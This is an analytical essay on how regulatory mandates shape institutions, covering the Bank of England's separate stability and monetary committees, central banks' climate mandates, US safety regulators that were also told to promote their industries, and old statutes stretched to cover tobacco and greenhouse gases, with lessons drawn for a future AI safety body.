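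The Bank of England's use of separate committees for financial stability and monetary policy was tested in autumn 2022. British pension funds had used government bonds as security for borrowing, and when bond prices fell sharply after a badly received budget, the funds had to sell bonds to raise cash, which pushed prices down further. The Financial Policy Committee recommended action, and the Bank bought £19.3 billion of bonds over 13 working days. Inflation was then about 10%, and the Monetary Policy Committee was raising interest rates and preparing to sell bonds. The Bank postponed the sales by a few weeks but kept raising rates. Having two committees made it easier to explain why the Bank was buying bonds while fighting inflation.

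The episode also showed the limits of the mandate. The committee had discussed the pension funds' borrowing in 2018, but it had no power to direct the pensions regulator. In March 2023 it recommended that the regulator's remit should cover financial stability. The committee faced a similar difficulty with banks' growing dependence on a few cloud computing companies. It said in 2021 that the authorities needed new measures, and Parliament legislated for them in 2023. The committee could raise both problems under its broad objective without waiting for a new law, but acting on them took longer.

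### Why Britain chose a second committee

If Parliament had told the Monetary Policy Committee to look after financial stability as well as inflation, the committee would have had two goals that can require different policies. Before the crisis, low inflation was a reason to keep interest rates low, while the rapid growth of banks' balance sheets was a reason to raise them. The interest rate is also a poor tool for restraining banks. Charlie Bean, a former deputy governor, estimated that a rate one percentage point higher from 2005 would have left their balance sheets only 3% smaller by 2008. It would also have reduced output by 3.5% and left inflation more than a percentage point further below target.

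*Monetary and Macroprudential Policies* (Broadbent, 2018) gives another reason for separate committees. Economists have long known that when only some of a job's goals are easy to measure, people neglect the others. Teachers, for example, may teach to the test when their schools are judged on exam results. Where the work can be divided, it makes sense to put the measurable goals in one job and the less measurable ones in another. Financial stability has no monthly index comparable to the inflation figures, so a single committee responsible for both would probably drift towards focusing on inflation.

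Broadbent shows how hard it is to tell whether a rare event has become less likely. Suppose there is an 8% chance of serious financial trouble each year and a reform cuts it to 4%. An observer who doesn't know about the reform sees only whether trouble occurs. If her initial estimate of 8% has a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, it will probably take more than 100 years for her estimate to fall to 6%, halfway to the true figure. If the standard deviation is 1 point, it will take well over 500 years.

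The wait is so long because her initial opinion counts as evidence. If it takes the form of a beta distribution, a common choice for an unknown probability, then an estimate m with standard deviation s carries as much weight as this many years of observation:

m(1 − m)/s² − 1

That gives 183 years for the looser opinion and 735 for the firmer one. On average, she gets halfway when the new evidence weighs as much as the old.

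As Broadbent says, real observers can do better because they can also look at banks' capital and at stress tests, which estimate how banks would cope with a severe shock. An AI safety body would need similar indicators.

Some economists would rather have one committee. Sushil Wadhwani, a former member of the Monetary Policy Committee, imagined a house price bubble in which the financial committee raises capital requirements. That slows the economy, the monetary committee cuts interest rates in response, and the boom continues. Broadbent thinks such conflicts are rare and that overlapping membership and secondary objectives can handle most of them. He was a deputy governor defending his own institution's structure, but the events of 2022 fit his view fairly well. A second committee protects a vague goal from a precise one, but it does not make the vague goal clearer. Tony Yates, a former adviser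 at the Bank, spoke of "nagging questions" about whether the new committee's objectives were specified carefully enough (BloombergQuint's *Osborne's BOE Policy Regime Inspires Surprise Plea by Broadbent* (2018)).

### Climate change under three mandates

Climate change can matter to a central bank in two ways. Floods, droughts and carbon taxes can affect prices and cause losses at commercial banks, which makes climate change a risk to the central bank's existing goals. A central bank might also adopt climate policy as a goal in itself and try to speed up the move away from fossil fuels. The legal texts treat this second role quite differently.

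| Central bank | Legal opening for climate as a goal | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| European Central Bank | A secondary objective in Article 127 of the EU treaty | All member states, by amending the treaty |
| Bank of England | A secondary objective, with content supplied by remit letters | The chancellor, by writing a new letter |
| Federal Reserve | None in its monetary policy goals, which are employment, stable prices and moderate long-term interest rates | Congress, by passing a law |

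Article 127 makes price stability the primary objective of the European Central Bank (ECB). As long as it doesn't compromise price stability, the ECB must also support the EU's general economic policies to contribute to the Union's aims. Those aims include environmental protection, growth, full employment and social progress. The treaty doesn't rank them, so the ECB has to choose which to emphasise.

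In July 2022 the ECB announced that it would tilt its corporate bond purchases towards companies with better climate performance. It justified this by its secondary objective and the need to protect its own balance sheet from climate-related losses. A year later it stopped reinvesting under its main bond-buying programme to help fight inflation, which left few purchases for the tilt to apply to. In July 2025 it announced a plan to lower the collateral value of some corporate bonds that the transition to a greener economy might hurt. The justification for that measure is financial risk, which is easier to defend under a narrow mandate.

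The Bank of England's climate mandate has changed under successive chancellors. In March 2021 Rishi Sunak added the transition to a net zero economy to the policy that the Bank must support. The Bank responded by favouring companies with stronger climate performance in its corporate bond purchases, but within months the Monetary Policy Committee decided to sell the whole portfolio to tighten policy. Jeremy Hunt's letters of late 2023 gave climate less prominence. Rachel Reeves then restored some of that prominence and extended the Financial Policy Committee's remit to risks from the loss of nature, as CIEEM's *Bank of England told to consider nature-related risks* reports.

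HM Treasury's *Remit and recommendations for the Financial Policy Committee* (2025) still included the goal of a net zero economy, but other priorities now compete with it. According to A&O Shearman's *HMT issues 2025 remit and recommendations to FPC for 2025/26* (2025), the chancellor's key priorities included a review of bank capital requirements to help growth and competitiveness. In October 2025 a Treasury minister answered a parliamentary question about a climate-resilient, nature-positive, net zero economy. The minister declined to comment on the Monetary Policy Committee's conduct and described its secondary objective as support for "broad-based and resilient growth" (Parallel Parliament, *Economic Growth*, 2025).

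In January 2023 Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell said that the Fed was not, and would not be, a "climate policymaker". He argued that it would be inappropriate to use monetary policy or bank supervision to promote a greener economy unless Congress explicitly legislated for it. But he accepted that supervisors should make sure banks understood their climate risks.

The Fed joined the Network for Greening the Financial System, an international group of central banks and supervisors, in December 2020, and praised it as a place to exchange ideas (AFP, *US Fed withdraws from global climate change initiative*, 2025). It left on January 17, 2025, three days before Donald Trump's inauguration, explaining that the network's work had broadened to issues "outside of the Board's statutory mandate" (Federal Reserve, 2025). The Board voted 5–0 to leave, with two governors abstaining (Yung, *Federal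 Reserve Withdraws From Climate Consortium*, 2025).

The network may have broadened, but Congress had not changed the Fed's monetary policy goals in those four years. Politics probably explains much of the timing. Republicans in Congress had criticised the Fed's membership, and Associated Press' *Federal Reserve says it will leave climate change organization* (2025) described the exit as a step that could insulate the Fed from criticism. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) thought it unsurprising that the Fed would "read the room". The network replied that it helps members manage climate risks within their mandates (NGFS, 2025).

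### The dispute over mandate creep

People who want central banks to do more on climate say that the secondary objectives already require it. They also argue that inaction isn't neutral, because heavy polluters borrow a lot, so a central bank that buys bonds in proportion to what companies issue will hold a large amount of their debt. CETEx, a research centre, wants the chancellor to ask the Bank for a transition plan that covers monetary policy and both kinds of financial regulation, with regular progress reports.

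Critics reply that steering credit away from some industries creates winners and losers, and that such choices belong to elected politicians, who can tax and legislate. They also think it endangers central banks' independence. Kevin Warsh, a former Fed governor, argued in an April 2025 lecture that the Fed invited political attack when it strayed outside its remit. In 2023 a House of Lords committee recommended cutting back the Bank of England's remit for a similar reason.

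The critics have the better case against central banks adopting climate goals, at least where the legislature has given no clear instruction, but a weaker case against treating climate as a financial risk. A supervisor who ignored likely flood losses on mortgages because climate is controversial would be repeating the minimalism of 2007. Policies that could serve either purpose are harder to judge. The ECB, for example, could defend its bond tilt as prudence or as support for government policy, and outsiders could not easily tell which motive had mattered more.

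### Tucker's principles for delegation

Paul Tucker, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability after the crisis, asks in his 2018 book *Unelected Power* when a democracy may hand power to officials whom voters can't remove. In a talk of the same name based on the book, Tucker (2023) groups his answers into criteria for whether to delegate, precepts for how to do it, and constraints on giving one body several missions.

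Tucker's criteria require a goal that the legislature can specify and outsiders can monitor. Money and Banking's *Making Unelected Power Legitimate* explains that he prefers a single goal, or a clear ranking if there are several, and that society's preferences about the problem should be reasonably stable. There should also be a commitment problem like the one that justified independent monetary policy, and the body should not have to make big choices about who gains and who loses.

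A body should take on several missions only if they are closely connected, each would qualify for delegation by itself, and combining them brings materially better results. Each mission needs its own committee, and most members of each committee should serve only on that one. Tucker wants the legislature to say in advance what happens, and who is accountable, when a crisis pushes the body to the limits of its mandate, so that officials do not have to improvise new powers and seek approval afterwards.

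The UK's 2007 arrangements fail most of these tests. The memorandum set out responsibilities that nobody could monitor, and it did not make clear who was in charge in an emergency. The 2012 reforms do much better. Financial stability has its own committee, and the original plan put only the governor and two deputies on both that committee and the monetary policy committee. The government also promised "a targeted new power for the Treasury" to settle who would be in charge in a crisis.

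The clear-goal test remains a problem. In 2010 the government said the Bank's stability objective was deliberately general, because the meaning of financial stability depends on context and changes over time. Tucker would have politicians set a standard for how severe a shock the system should withstand. The 2012 Act comes closer to this by directing the committee towards resilience, but it sets no standard. The system's good fit with the other tests is weak evidence for the principles, because Tucker was a senior official at the Bank while the system was being built.

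Climate policy does badly as a goal because preferences are unstable, as the British letters and the Fed's reversal show, and the choices create obvious winners and losers. Climate risk to banks passes more easily because it belongs to a mission the supervisor already has. Brookings' *A veteran central banker's advice to Congress and the Fed* reports that Tucker wants Congress to be much more specific about the Fed's objectives. More specific wording could have settled whether the climate network was within the Fed's mandate, whichever answer Congress preferred.

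Wilkins (2026), an external member of the Financial Policy Committee, makes the same distinction between kinds of mandate. In a talk, Wilkins calls monetary policy and financial stability "related, but not twins" and argues that different mandates need different frameworks. The talk's section on governance is headed "flexibility without mission creep".

If applied strictly, though, Tucker's criteria would stop legislators from giving an independent body responsibility for almost any new risk, because when a danger first appears, the public has no settled view of it and nobody knows which tools work. The 2012 Act avoids this problem by making the committee's functions broader than its powers. The committee may monitor any systemic risk as soon as it notices one, but it can issue binding directions only with tools that the Treasury and Parliament have approved.

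## Safety regulators that were also told to promote their industry

Britain gave financial stability its own committee partly because a goal that is hard to measure tends to lose out to one that is easy to measure. By contrast, three American safety regulators were each responsible for decades for both the safety and the development of an industry. Each lost some or all of the development job after a scandal or disaster. They are the obvious precedents for making safety an AI body's only purpose.

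### The Atomic Energy Commission

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened nuclear technology, a government monopoly in the United States since 1946, to private companies. It instructed the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which already ran the nuclear weapons programme, "to encourage widespread participation in the development and utilization of atomic energy" for peaceful purposes. It also told the AEC to protect the public from radiation. Walker (2000), in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–1999*, judges that the AEC's duties were in many respects "inseparable and incompatible".

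Much of the urgency came from fear of foreign rivals. One commissioner warned in 1953 of a "nuclear power race" with the Soviet Union. Another, Willard Libby, worried in 1955 that unnecessary regulation would end the technology before it could develop.

The conflict soon showed in the AEC's decisions. In January 1956 a group of utilities applied to build a fast breeder reactor, a design that produces more fuel than it uses, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's panel of outside experts reported internally that there was too little information to be sure the reactor could run there safely, but the AEC still granted a construction permit.

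By 1966 the same panel was worried that if a large reactor lost its cooling water, molten fuel might break through the containment building. Safety would therefore depend on emergency cooling systems that nobody had tested properly. The AEC was planning a test reactor in Idaho but diverted money from that project and other safety research to the fast breeder. In late 1970 and early 1971, small preliminary tests found that about 90% of the emergency coolant escaped through the same break as the original water and never reached the core. The model core was nine inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor, so the results were far from conclusive. But the AEC tried to keep them from the public and even from its congressional overseers. Utilities were pressing for faster licensing at the time, and the AEC's chairman was asking President Nixon to back the breeder.

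The combined mandate also affected how the AEC treated a risk that the 1954 act had not covered. In the 1960s conservationists began to worry that warm water from power stations was harming fish. The AEC replied that the act let it regulate only radiation, and the Justice Department and the courts agreed. Members of Congress proposed bills to extend its authority, but the AEC opposed them unless fossil-fuel plants had to meet the same standard, because it feared that nuclear power would lose business to those plants. A regulator with no duty to promote nuclear power would have lacked the same authority, but it would have had less reason to oppose the bills.

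The Senate Committee on Government Operations' *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (1974), a report on a bill to split the Atomic Energy Commission, cited growing criticism of a "basic conflict" between regulating the nuclear industry and developing its technology. It described the regulatory staff as "weak and undernourished". In 1969 regulation received $9 million, or 3.8%, of the $239 million budgeted for civilian reactor development and regulation. Regulation's share reached 14% in 1974, but by then the number of plants that utilities had built, ordered or announced had more than doubled, to 247.

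The U.S. Congress passed an act with the same title that October. The act abolished the AEC and moved weapons and energy research to a new development agency and licensing to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). It also gave the NRC a research office, which the Senate committee had pressed for because managers on the AEC's development side had run the agency's safety research. The committee expected the regulators' operating budget to rise from $54.4 million to $125.4 million in a year, including $53 million for safety research.

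The split had other motives besides safety. A White House document in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library describes it as "a reform long sought by many groups", but Nixon had proposed it during the energy crisis, and a separate agency was also supposed to license reactors faster.

### The Federal Aviation Administration

A 1958 law required the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to regulate air commerce to promote "its development and safety". The agency also had to encourage and develop civil aviation (Lunken, *What Prompted Congress to Change the FAA's Original 'Dual Mandate'?*).

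On May 11, 1996, a ValuJet airliner caught fire and crashed in the Florida Everglades, killing 110 people. The transportation secretary and the head of the FAA immediately declared the airline safe. The Los Angeles Times' *FAA Reform for Safer Skies* (1996) criticized the FAA for taking five weeks to ground the airline, where its inspectors had been finding problems since 1994. The plane's cargo hold had no fire-suppression system, and FAA rules did not require one, according to the NTSB, the separate federal board that investigates accidents. The board had recommended fire protection for such holds in 1988. It concluded that the plane would probably not have crashed if the FAA had followed that advice, the Los Angeles Times (1997) reported. Some legal scholars blamed the FAA's mandate to both protect passengers and promote the industry, arguing that the two goals were incompatible. The transportation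 secretary asked Congress to reconsider the mandate.

The U.S. Congress amended the law that October, in a section headed "Elimination of dual mandate". It made safety and security "the highest priorities in air commerce", deleted the reference to developing air commerce, and cut "promoting" from "promoting, encouraging". But the FAA kept its duty to encourage civil aviation, and the same section extended that duty to "new aviation technology".

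Even these changes were largely meant to improve appearances. In the report explaining the final text, U.S. House and Senate negotiators wrote that they did not intend to change the FAA's organisation or functions. They wanted to address "any public perceptions that might exist" of a conflict.

### The Minerals Management Service

The interior secretary created the Minerals Management Service by order in 1982. It administered an offshore drilling law whose policy was to make the seabed available for "expeditious and orderly development, subject to environmental safeguards". The service leased areas to oil companies, collected the government's share of the revenue and enforced safety rules on the rigs.

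In April 2010 a blowout at a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico destroyed the Deepwater Horizon rig, killed 11 workers and caused the largest oil spill in US waters. A presidential commission found that the Minerals Management Service, which regulated offshore drilling, had from its creation "a built-in incentive to promote offshore drilling", as quoted in Safety+Health's *Blame to go around*. Bob Graham, the commission's co-chairman, said this conflict had consistently led to "revenue trumping safety", according to ENR's *Oil-Spill Panel Seeks Industry, Federal Actions*.

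The commission blamed other factors besides the mandate. In testimony to the House Natural Resources Committee, it traced the immediate causes to mistakes by BP and two contractors, Halliburton and Transocean. Graham also said that the Interior Department lacked the expertise to enforce its own rules, and the commission wanted the department to pay enough to attract first-rate engineers (KUNC (2011)).

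Within weeks of the explosion, the interior secretary issued an order breaking up the service. The commission's co-chairmen thought this did not go far enough, because the new divisions still reported to the same senior official. By October 2011 the department had put leasing, safety enforcement and revenue collection in three separate offices. Congress left the policy of "expeditious" development in the law.

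### Why the safety duty tends to lose

None of these agencies had orders to neglect safety. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) explains how such neglect can happen without orders. In its model, an employer wants a worker to do several tasks that compete for the same time and attention, but can reward only the results it can measure. Rewarding one task makes the worker do more of it and less of the others.

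If two tasks are equally tiring per hour and the employer cannot measure one of them at all, any reward for the measured task draws all of the worker's effort to it. If the unmeasured task is essential, the employer does best to pay a fixed wage with no reward for results.

For a regulator, the legislature acts as the employer, and the rewards are praise, budgets and promotions. Legislators can count reactor licences and oil revenue, but not the accidents that inspectors prevented.

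A small example with invented numbers shows how far this can shift an agency's work. An agency has 100 staff, and puts s of them on safety and l on licensing new projects. The benefit to the public is

4√s + 3√l

so each extra person on a task adds less than the one before. The agency, however, cares about the credit it receives, which is a√s + b√l. It moves people between the tasks until one more person would earn the same credit on either, which happens when

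s/l = (a/b)²

If the legislature saw everything, a would be 4 and b would be 3, and the agency would choose the division that is best for the public. If the legislature sees only a quarter of the safety work, a falls to 1.

| What earns the agency credit | Safety staff | Licensing staff | Benefit to the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of its work (a = 4, b = 3) | 64 | 36 | 50.0 |
| A quarter of safety work, all licensing (a = 1, b = 3) | 10 | 90 | 41.1 |
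| The same, with credit for licensing doubled (a = 1, b = 6) | 3 | 97 | 36.2 |
| A quarter of safety work, a quarter of licensing (a = 1, b = 0.75) | 64 | 36 | 50.0 |
| Safety work only (a = 1, b = 0) | 100 | 0 | 40.0 |

Doubling the credit for licences, as a growth target might, reduces the safety staff from 10 to 3, even though safety earns as much credit as before. Cutting the credit for licences to a quarter restores the best division of staff. Holmstrom and Milgrom similarly argue that employers can encourage a task they cannot measure by weakening the rewards for competing tasks.

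Their other remedy is to separate the measurable tasks from the rest, as Britain did with its two committees. This is the theoretical case for splitting an agency. But a split does not help if the money is divided as before. If the legislature in the example creates a safety body with 10 staff and a licensing body with 90, the public is no better off. The AEC's regulators, with 3.8% of the reactor budget in 1969, would have been weak even as a separate agency. Congress seems to have recognised this, because the 1974 act called for adequate technical resources on both sides of the split.

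The model also allows for duties that belong together because work on one makes the other easier. In that case, rewarding the measured task increases effort on both. Engineers who develop reactors may be better at seeing how reactors fail, and a separate regulator loses daily contact with them. Congress tried to limit this loss by requiring other federal agencies to provide the NRC with research services, information and access to their laboratories.

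### What separation did not fix

The NRC had existed for four years when a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania on March 28, 1979. The operators misread the signs and cut the emergency cooling to a trickle, and about half of the reactor's core melted. Regulators and the industry had assumed that a serious loss of coolant would start with a large broken pipe, so they had paid little attention to small failures made worse by human error. Similar malfunctions had occurred at other plants, but nobody had put the reports together and passed on the lesson.

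The NRC no longer had any duty to promote nuclear power, so that duty can't have been the direct cause of the accident. But the NRC had inherited its staff and many of its assumptions from the AEC, which had also approved the plant's construction. The containment building held, and very little radiation escaped. Afterwards the NRC used its existing mandate to set up an office to analyse operating data, tighten operator training and station at least two inspectors at every plant site.

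The Boeing 737 MAX crashes are harder to reconcile with the view that a mandate's wording can make a regulator put safety first. Safety had been the FAA's highest statutory priority for 22 years when a 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018. Another crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, and the two crashes killed 346 people. On both flights, software that relied on a single sensor repeatedly pushed the nose down.

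In its 2020 report on the crashes, the House transportation committee blamed Boeing for its design and for withholding information from the FAA. It also criticised the FAA for delegating certification work to the manufacturer's own employees. About 1,500 people at Boeing did this work, overseen by an FAA office of around 45. The committee found several cases in which FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's urging. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime if nobody fixed the software. The FAA warned pilots but let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix.

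These findings point to delegation, staffing and safety culture. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling quoted a popular definition of safety culture as doing the right thing even when nobody is watching. A legislature can put safety first in a statute without creating that habit.

Still, the MAX is a poor test of separating promotion from safety regulation, because that never happened at the FAA. The 1996 amendment changed a few phrases, and its drafters said they wanted the agency to carry on as before. Congress also pressed the FAA to make fuller use of delegation, in a law signed 24 days before the first crash. In December 2020, Congress responded to the crashes mostly by changing how delegation works, for example by giving the FAA a say over which company employees may act on its behalf.

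### When safety is the only goal

A regulator that answers only for safety has the opposite bias, toward refusing licenses, because people notice a reactor accident far more than a reactor that was never built. In the invented example, an agency that gets credit only for safety grants no licenses, which leaves the public slightly worse off than the lopsided dual mandate does.

Supporters of nuclear power think this describes the NRC. According to an executive order Donald Trump signed in May 2025, the United States authorised 133 reactors between 1954 and 1978 that companies later completed, but only two of those authorised since have entered commercial operation. Delay can also lead to deaths, because coal kills far more people than nuclear power for the same amount of electricity, mainly through air pollution. Those deaths are outside the NRC's mandate.

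The reactor count is weak evidence against the mandate itself. Growth in electricity demand slowed in the 1970s, construction costs rose sharply, and utilities had begun cancelling orders before the Three Mile Island accident. The NRC licensed the two recent reactors, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, in 2012, but they started up about seven years late and far over budget. Regulation may have contributed to the high costs, but a narrow mandate does not explain most of the delay at Vogtle.

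Congress tried a modest correction in the ADVANCE Act of July 2024, which gave the NRC a year to rewrite its mission statement so that licensing would be efficient and would not "unnecessarily limit" the use of nuclear energy or its benefits to society. The act also gave the NRC new tools to strengthen its workforce, according to the agency's *Governing Legislation*. In January 2025 the NRC adopted a statement about protecting the public by "enabling the safe and secure use and deployment" of nuclear technology. The NRC still has no duty to encourage anyone to build a reactor, so this isn't a return to 1954. The word "unnecessarily" allows any limit that safety requires, but the NRC has to consider the benefits that would be lost.

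Trump's order goes much further. It directs the NRC to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months, to weigh the economic and national security benefits of nuclear power alongside safety, and to revise its regulations wholesale by November 2026. An executive order cannot amend the Atomic Energy Act, so the NRC still has a legal duty to protect the public. But it is much easier to measure whether the NRC meets a deadline than how thorough its reviews are, which is the problem Holmstrom and Milgrom warn about.

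The early effects have been on the NRC's independence and priorities. In June 2025 Trump dismissed one of its commissioners, Christopher Hanson, who said the president had given no cause. The 1974 act lists inefficiency, neglect of duty and malfeasance as grounds for removal. During a later lapse in federal funding, the NRC suspended normal operations but continued critical safety work and tasks specified in the order, according to a notice on its website.

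Reviews have also become faster. In December 2025 NRC staff finished the safety review of a TerraPower reactor in Wyoming a month ahead of an already shortened timetable. That review had started a year before the order, so the ADVANCE Act and earlier reforms may partly explain its speed. Nobody will know for a long time whether faster reviews are worse, because serious reactor accidents are even rarer than financial crises.

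### Growth as a lower-ranking duty

Britain has tried to make regulators consider growth without giving it equal status. The Deregulation Act 2015 requires many of them to "have regard to the desirability of promoting economic growth". They must consider growth but can still decide that something else matters more. The duty took effect in 2017, and ministers extended it to the energy, water and communications regulators in 2024.

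Financial regulators have a stronger duty. Before the 2008 crisis, the Financial Services Authority had to have regard to Britain's competitive position. The Treasury later concluded that too much concern for competitiveness had encouraged light-touch regulation, and Parliament dropped the requirement in 2012. The Financial Services and Markets Act 2023 restored it with a higher rank, giving the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority a secondary objective to support the economy's international competitiveness and its growth in the medium to long term.

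In January 2025, for example, the Prudential Regulation Authority postponed new international rules on bank capital by a year, to January 2027. It said that American regulators had not settled their own plans and that it had considered competitiveness and growth. The delay probably did little harm to safety, because the authority expected the rules to raise large British banks' capital requirements by less than 1% overall. Postponing rules with larger effects would be a better test of whether the primary objective comes first.

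A regulator whose goals are ranked knows which to put first when they openly conflict. The ranking has less influence on how staff divide their time, and at the AEC, safety research lost staff time to the breeder reactor. Both financial regulators publish figures on how quickly they process firms' applications, but they have no equally simple figure for the failures they prevent. Legislators who add an innovation duty to a safety body's mandate, as a pending bill would for the US AI centre, therefore need to decide what the body will count and publish as well as which goal comes first.

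## Old statutes facing tobacco, greenhouse gases and cloned embryos

When conservationists asked the Atomic Energy Commission to deal with warm water from power stations, it answered that its statute covered only radiation. Similar disputes arise whenever an old statute is applied to a new danger. The outcome depends on how broad the wording is, who interprets it, and whether anyone besides the legislature may extend it. Disputes over an American drug law of 1938, an American clean air law of 1970 and a British embryo law of 1990 had very different results.

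### Tobacco

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates drugs and medical devices under the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938. The act defines drugs to include any article other than food "intended to affect the structure or any function of the body". A cigarette arguably fits this definition. But from 1914 the agency and its predecessor told Congress that they had no authority over tobacco unless a seller made health claims for it.

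In August 1996 the FDA reversed its position and concluded that nicotine is a drug, and that manufacturers intended its effects because they designed cigarettes to deliver active doses. It therefore classed cigarettes as drug-delivery devices. Its new rules banned sales to anyone under 18, required retailers to check the photo identification of buyers under 27, and limited most print advertising to black-and-white text.

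Tobacco companies sued, and in March 2000 they won five to four in the U.S. Supreme Court. The majority opinion in *Food and Drug Administration v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corporation* (2000) accepts that tobacco may be the greatest single threat to American public health. But if cigarettes were devices, the FDA would have had to ban them, because the 1938 act requires a reasonable assurance that every device is safe and the agency had itself documented that cigarettes are not. The FDA only wanted to keep them away from children. Congress plainly expected cigarettes to stay on sale, because since 1965 it had passed laws on how companies could label and advertise them. It passed those laws while the FDA was telling it that the agency had no jurisdiction.

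Justice Sandra Day O'Connor also argued, more generally, that if Congress had wanted an agency to settle a question this important to the economy and to politics, it would not have said so "in so cryptic a fashion". This argument later became a foundation of the major questions doctrine.

Congress took nine more years to give the FDA the authority it had claimed. The Tobacco Control Act of June 2009 created a separate set of powers for a product that is dangerous even when people use it as intended. The test for restrictions on sales and advertising is whether they are "appropriate for the protection of the public health", so the FDA does not have to call a cigarette safe. The act applied at once to cigarettes, cigarette tobacco, roll-your-own tobacco and smokeless tobacco. Congress also delegated a broad power to update this list. Under the U.S. Code's *FDA authority over tobacco products*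 (2024), the FDA can issue a regulation to "deem" other tobacco products covered.

E-cigarettes were already on sale in the United States when Congress wrote that list. The FDA first tried to block imports of them as unapproved drug devices, but in December 2010 a federal appeals court ruled in *Sottera* that e-cigarettes sold without therapeutic claims were tobacco products. The agency proposed a rule to cover them in 2014 and published the final version on May 10, 2016, nearly seven years after it received the power to do so. FDA's *Deeming Tobacco Products To Be Subject to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act* (2016) covered every remaining product that met the statutory definition, except accessories. It also covered products that nobody had invented yet, such as a nasal spray that delivers nicotine without being a medicine, so the FDA would not need a new rule for each one.

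Even then, the agency let manufacturers keep existing products on the market while they prepared applications for review. By 2019 more than five million American school pupils were using e-cigarettes. An earlier rule might not have prevented this, but the FDA would have begun its reviews before the products had millions of young users.

A limit on the deeming power mattered more than the delay. The FDA could extend its authority to any tobacco product, but it could not change the definition of a tobacco product as one "made or derived from tobacco". In February 2021 the vaping company Puff Bar began selling e-cigarettes with nicotine made in a laboratory and claimed to be exempt, according to *An electronic cigarette pod system delivering 6-methyl nicotine, a synthetic nicotine analog*. Congress closed this gap on March 15, 2022, with one sentence in a large spending act. The new authority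 took effect 30 days later, about 14 months after Puff Bar began these sales. The agency's announcement, FDA (2022), mentions reports that manufacturers had switched to synthetic nicotine to evade regulation.

Manufacturers then turned to 6-methylnicotine, which is nicotine with a small chemical group added. It acts on the same brain receptors but falls outside the legal definition of "nicotine", and sellers market it as exempt from FDA review. Others sell products containing nicotinamide instead of nicotine. *Marketing of nicotinamide as nicotine replacement in electronic cigarettes and smokeless tobacco* attributes the repeated loopholes to narrow or unclear definitions of "nicotine" and "tobacco product". The Trump administration's budget proposal for fiscal 2027 would widen the definition to include chemical relatives of nicotine, according to blue News' *Worse than nicotine*.

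The 1938 act defined drugs by their effect on the body, but the wording was so general that the Supreme Court did not accept that it included cigarettes. A better definition of these products would name the subject, so that nobody doubts that Congress meant to regulate it, and also describe the effect, so that changing the recipe doesn't put a product outside the law.

### Greenhouse gases

The Clean Air Act of 1970 had much broader wording. It requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to limit new vehicles' emissions of any "air pollutant" that contributes to pollution which "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger public health or welfare". The Act defines an air pollutant, roughly, as any substance that enters the outdoor air as an agent of pollution, and it counts effects on climate as effects on welfare.

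Environmental groups petitioned the EPA in 1999 to regulate greenhouse gases from cars. The EPA refused in 2003, citing the tobacco case and arguing that Congress would not have handed over so important a matter in such general terms. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007) the Supreme Court disagreed, again by five votes to four. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that the Congresses behind the act may not have known that burning fossil fuels could warm the planet, but they did know that without flexibility, "changing circumstances and scientific developments would soon render the Clean Air Act obsolete". On this view, Congress deliberately used broad wording to cover risks it couldn't yet identify.

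Stevens reasoned that the tobacco case did not control this one because treating greenhouse gases as pollutants would lead to emission limits, not a ban on cars, and because Congress had passed no laws that conflicted with the EPA's authority. Before the petition, the EPA had also never told Congress that it lacked this authority. Justice Antonin Scalia objected in dissent that the majority's reading would make everything airborne, "from Frisbees to flatulence", an air pollutant.

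The Clean Air Act's broad term "air pollutant" let the EPA regulate greenhouse gases, but the agency could not adjust the act's fixed thresholds to suit them. In December 2009 the EPA issued its endangerment finding, which formally determined that six greenhouse gases threaten public health and welfare. Standards for vehicles followed. But "air pollutant" also appears in parts of the act that suit carbon dioxide badly. One part requires a permit for any large new source of pollution, and sets the threshold at 100 or 250 tons a year. Those figures make sense for soot, but a big office building can emit that much carbon dioxide. Applying them literally would have raised the number of construction permits from about 800 a year to nearly 82,000, so the EPA substituted much higher figures. In *Utility Air Regulatory Group v. EPA* (2014) the Supreme Court held that an agency can't rewrite a number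 in a statute, and that the EPA could not require a permit because of greenhouse gases alone.

The EPA's plan for existing power stations failed for another reason. The act requires the agency to base limits on the "best system of emission reduction", which for decades had mostly meant cleaner equipment or better practice at each plant. In 2015 the agency counted a national shift from coal towards gas, wind and solar power as such a system. The Supreme Court suspended the plan in 2016, so it never took effect. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the court struck down the plan's legal basis by six votes to three.

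Chief Justice John Roberts's opinion was the first majority opinion to use the name "major questions doctrine". Under the doctrine, a court first asks whether an agency claims a power of extraordinary economic and political significance, in circumstances that make it doubtful that Congress meant to grant it. If so, the agency must point to "clear congressional authorization", not just a plausible reading of the statute. The Court was suspicious of the power plant plan because the statute was old, the EPA had rarely used the provision and had never read it this way, and Congress had considered and rejected similar schemes.

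Justice Elena Kagan replied in dissent that Congress writes broad delegations so that agencies can respond to big new problems. She also pointed out that the power industry had met the plan's target through market forces alone, which makes it harder to call the plan transformative.

Cass Sunstein had already shown in *There Are Two Major Questions Doctrines* (2021) that the Court was using two different ideas. In the weak version, judges interpret an important provision themselves instead of deferring to the agency. In the strong version, the agency loses unless Congress clearly authorized its action. The Court adopted the strong version in *West Virginia*. *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) then extended the weak version to every question of statutory interpretation.

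*Loper Bright* concerned herring fishing companies that had to pay for the federal observers on their boats, under a statute that did not clearly provide for this. Since the *Chevron* decision of 1984, courts had accepted an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute if it was reasonable. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* and told judges to find the best reading themselves, though they may still find an agency's view persuasive. Under the ruling, drafters can still give an agency discretion by authorising it to define a term or by using a flexible word such as "appropriate". Judges then determine the limits of that discretion and check that the agency reasoned properly within them.

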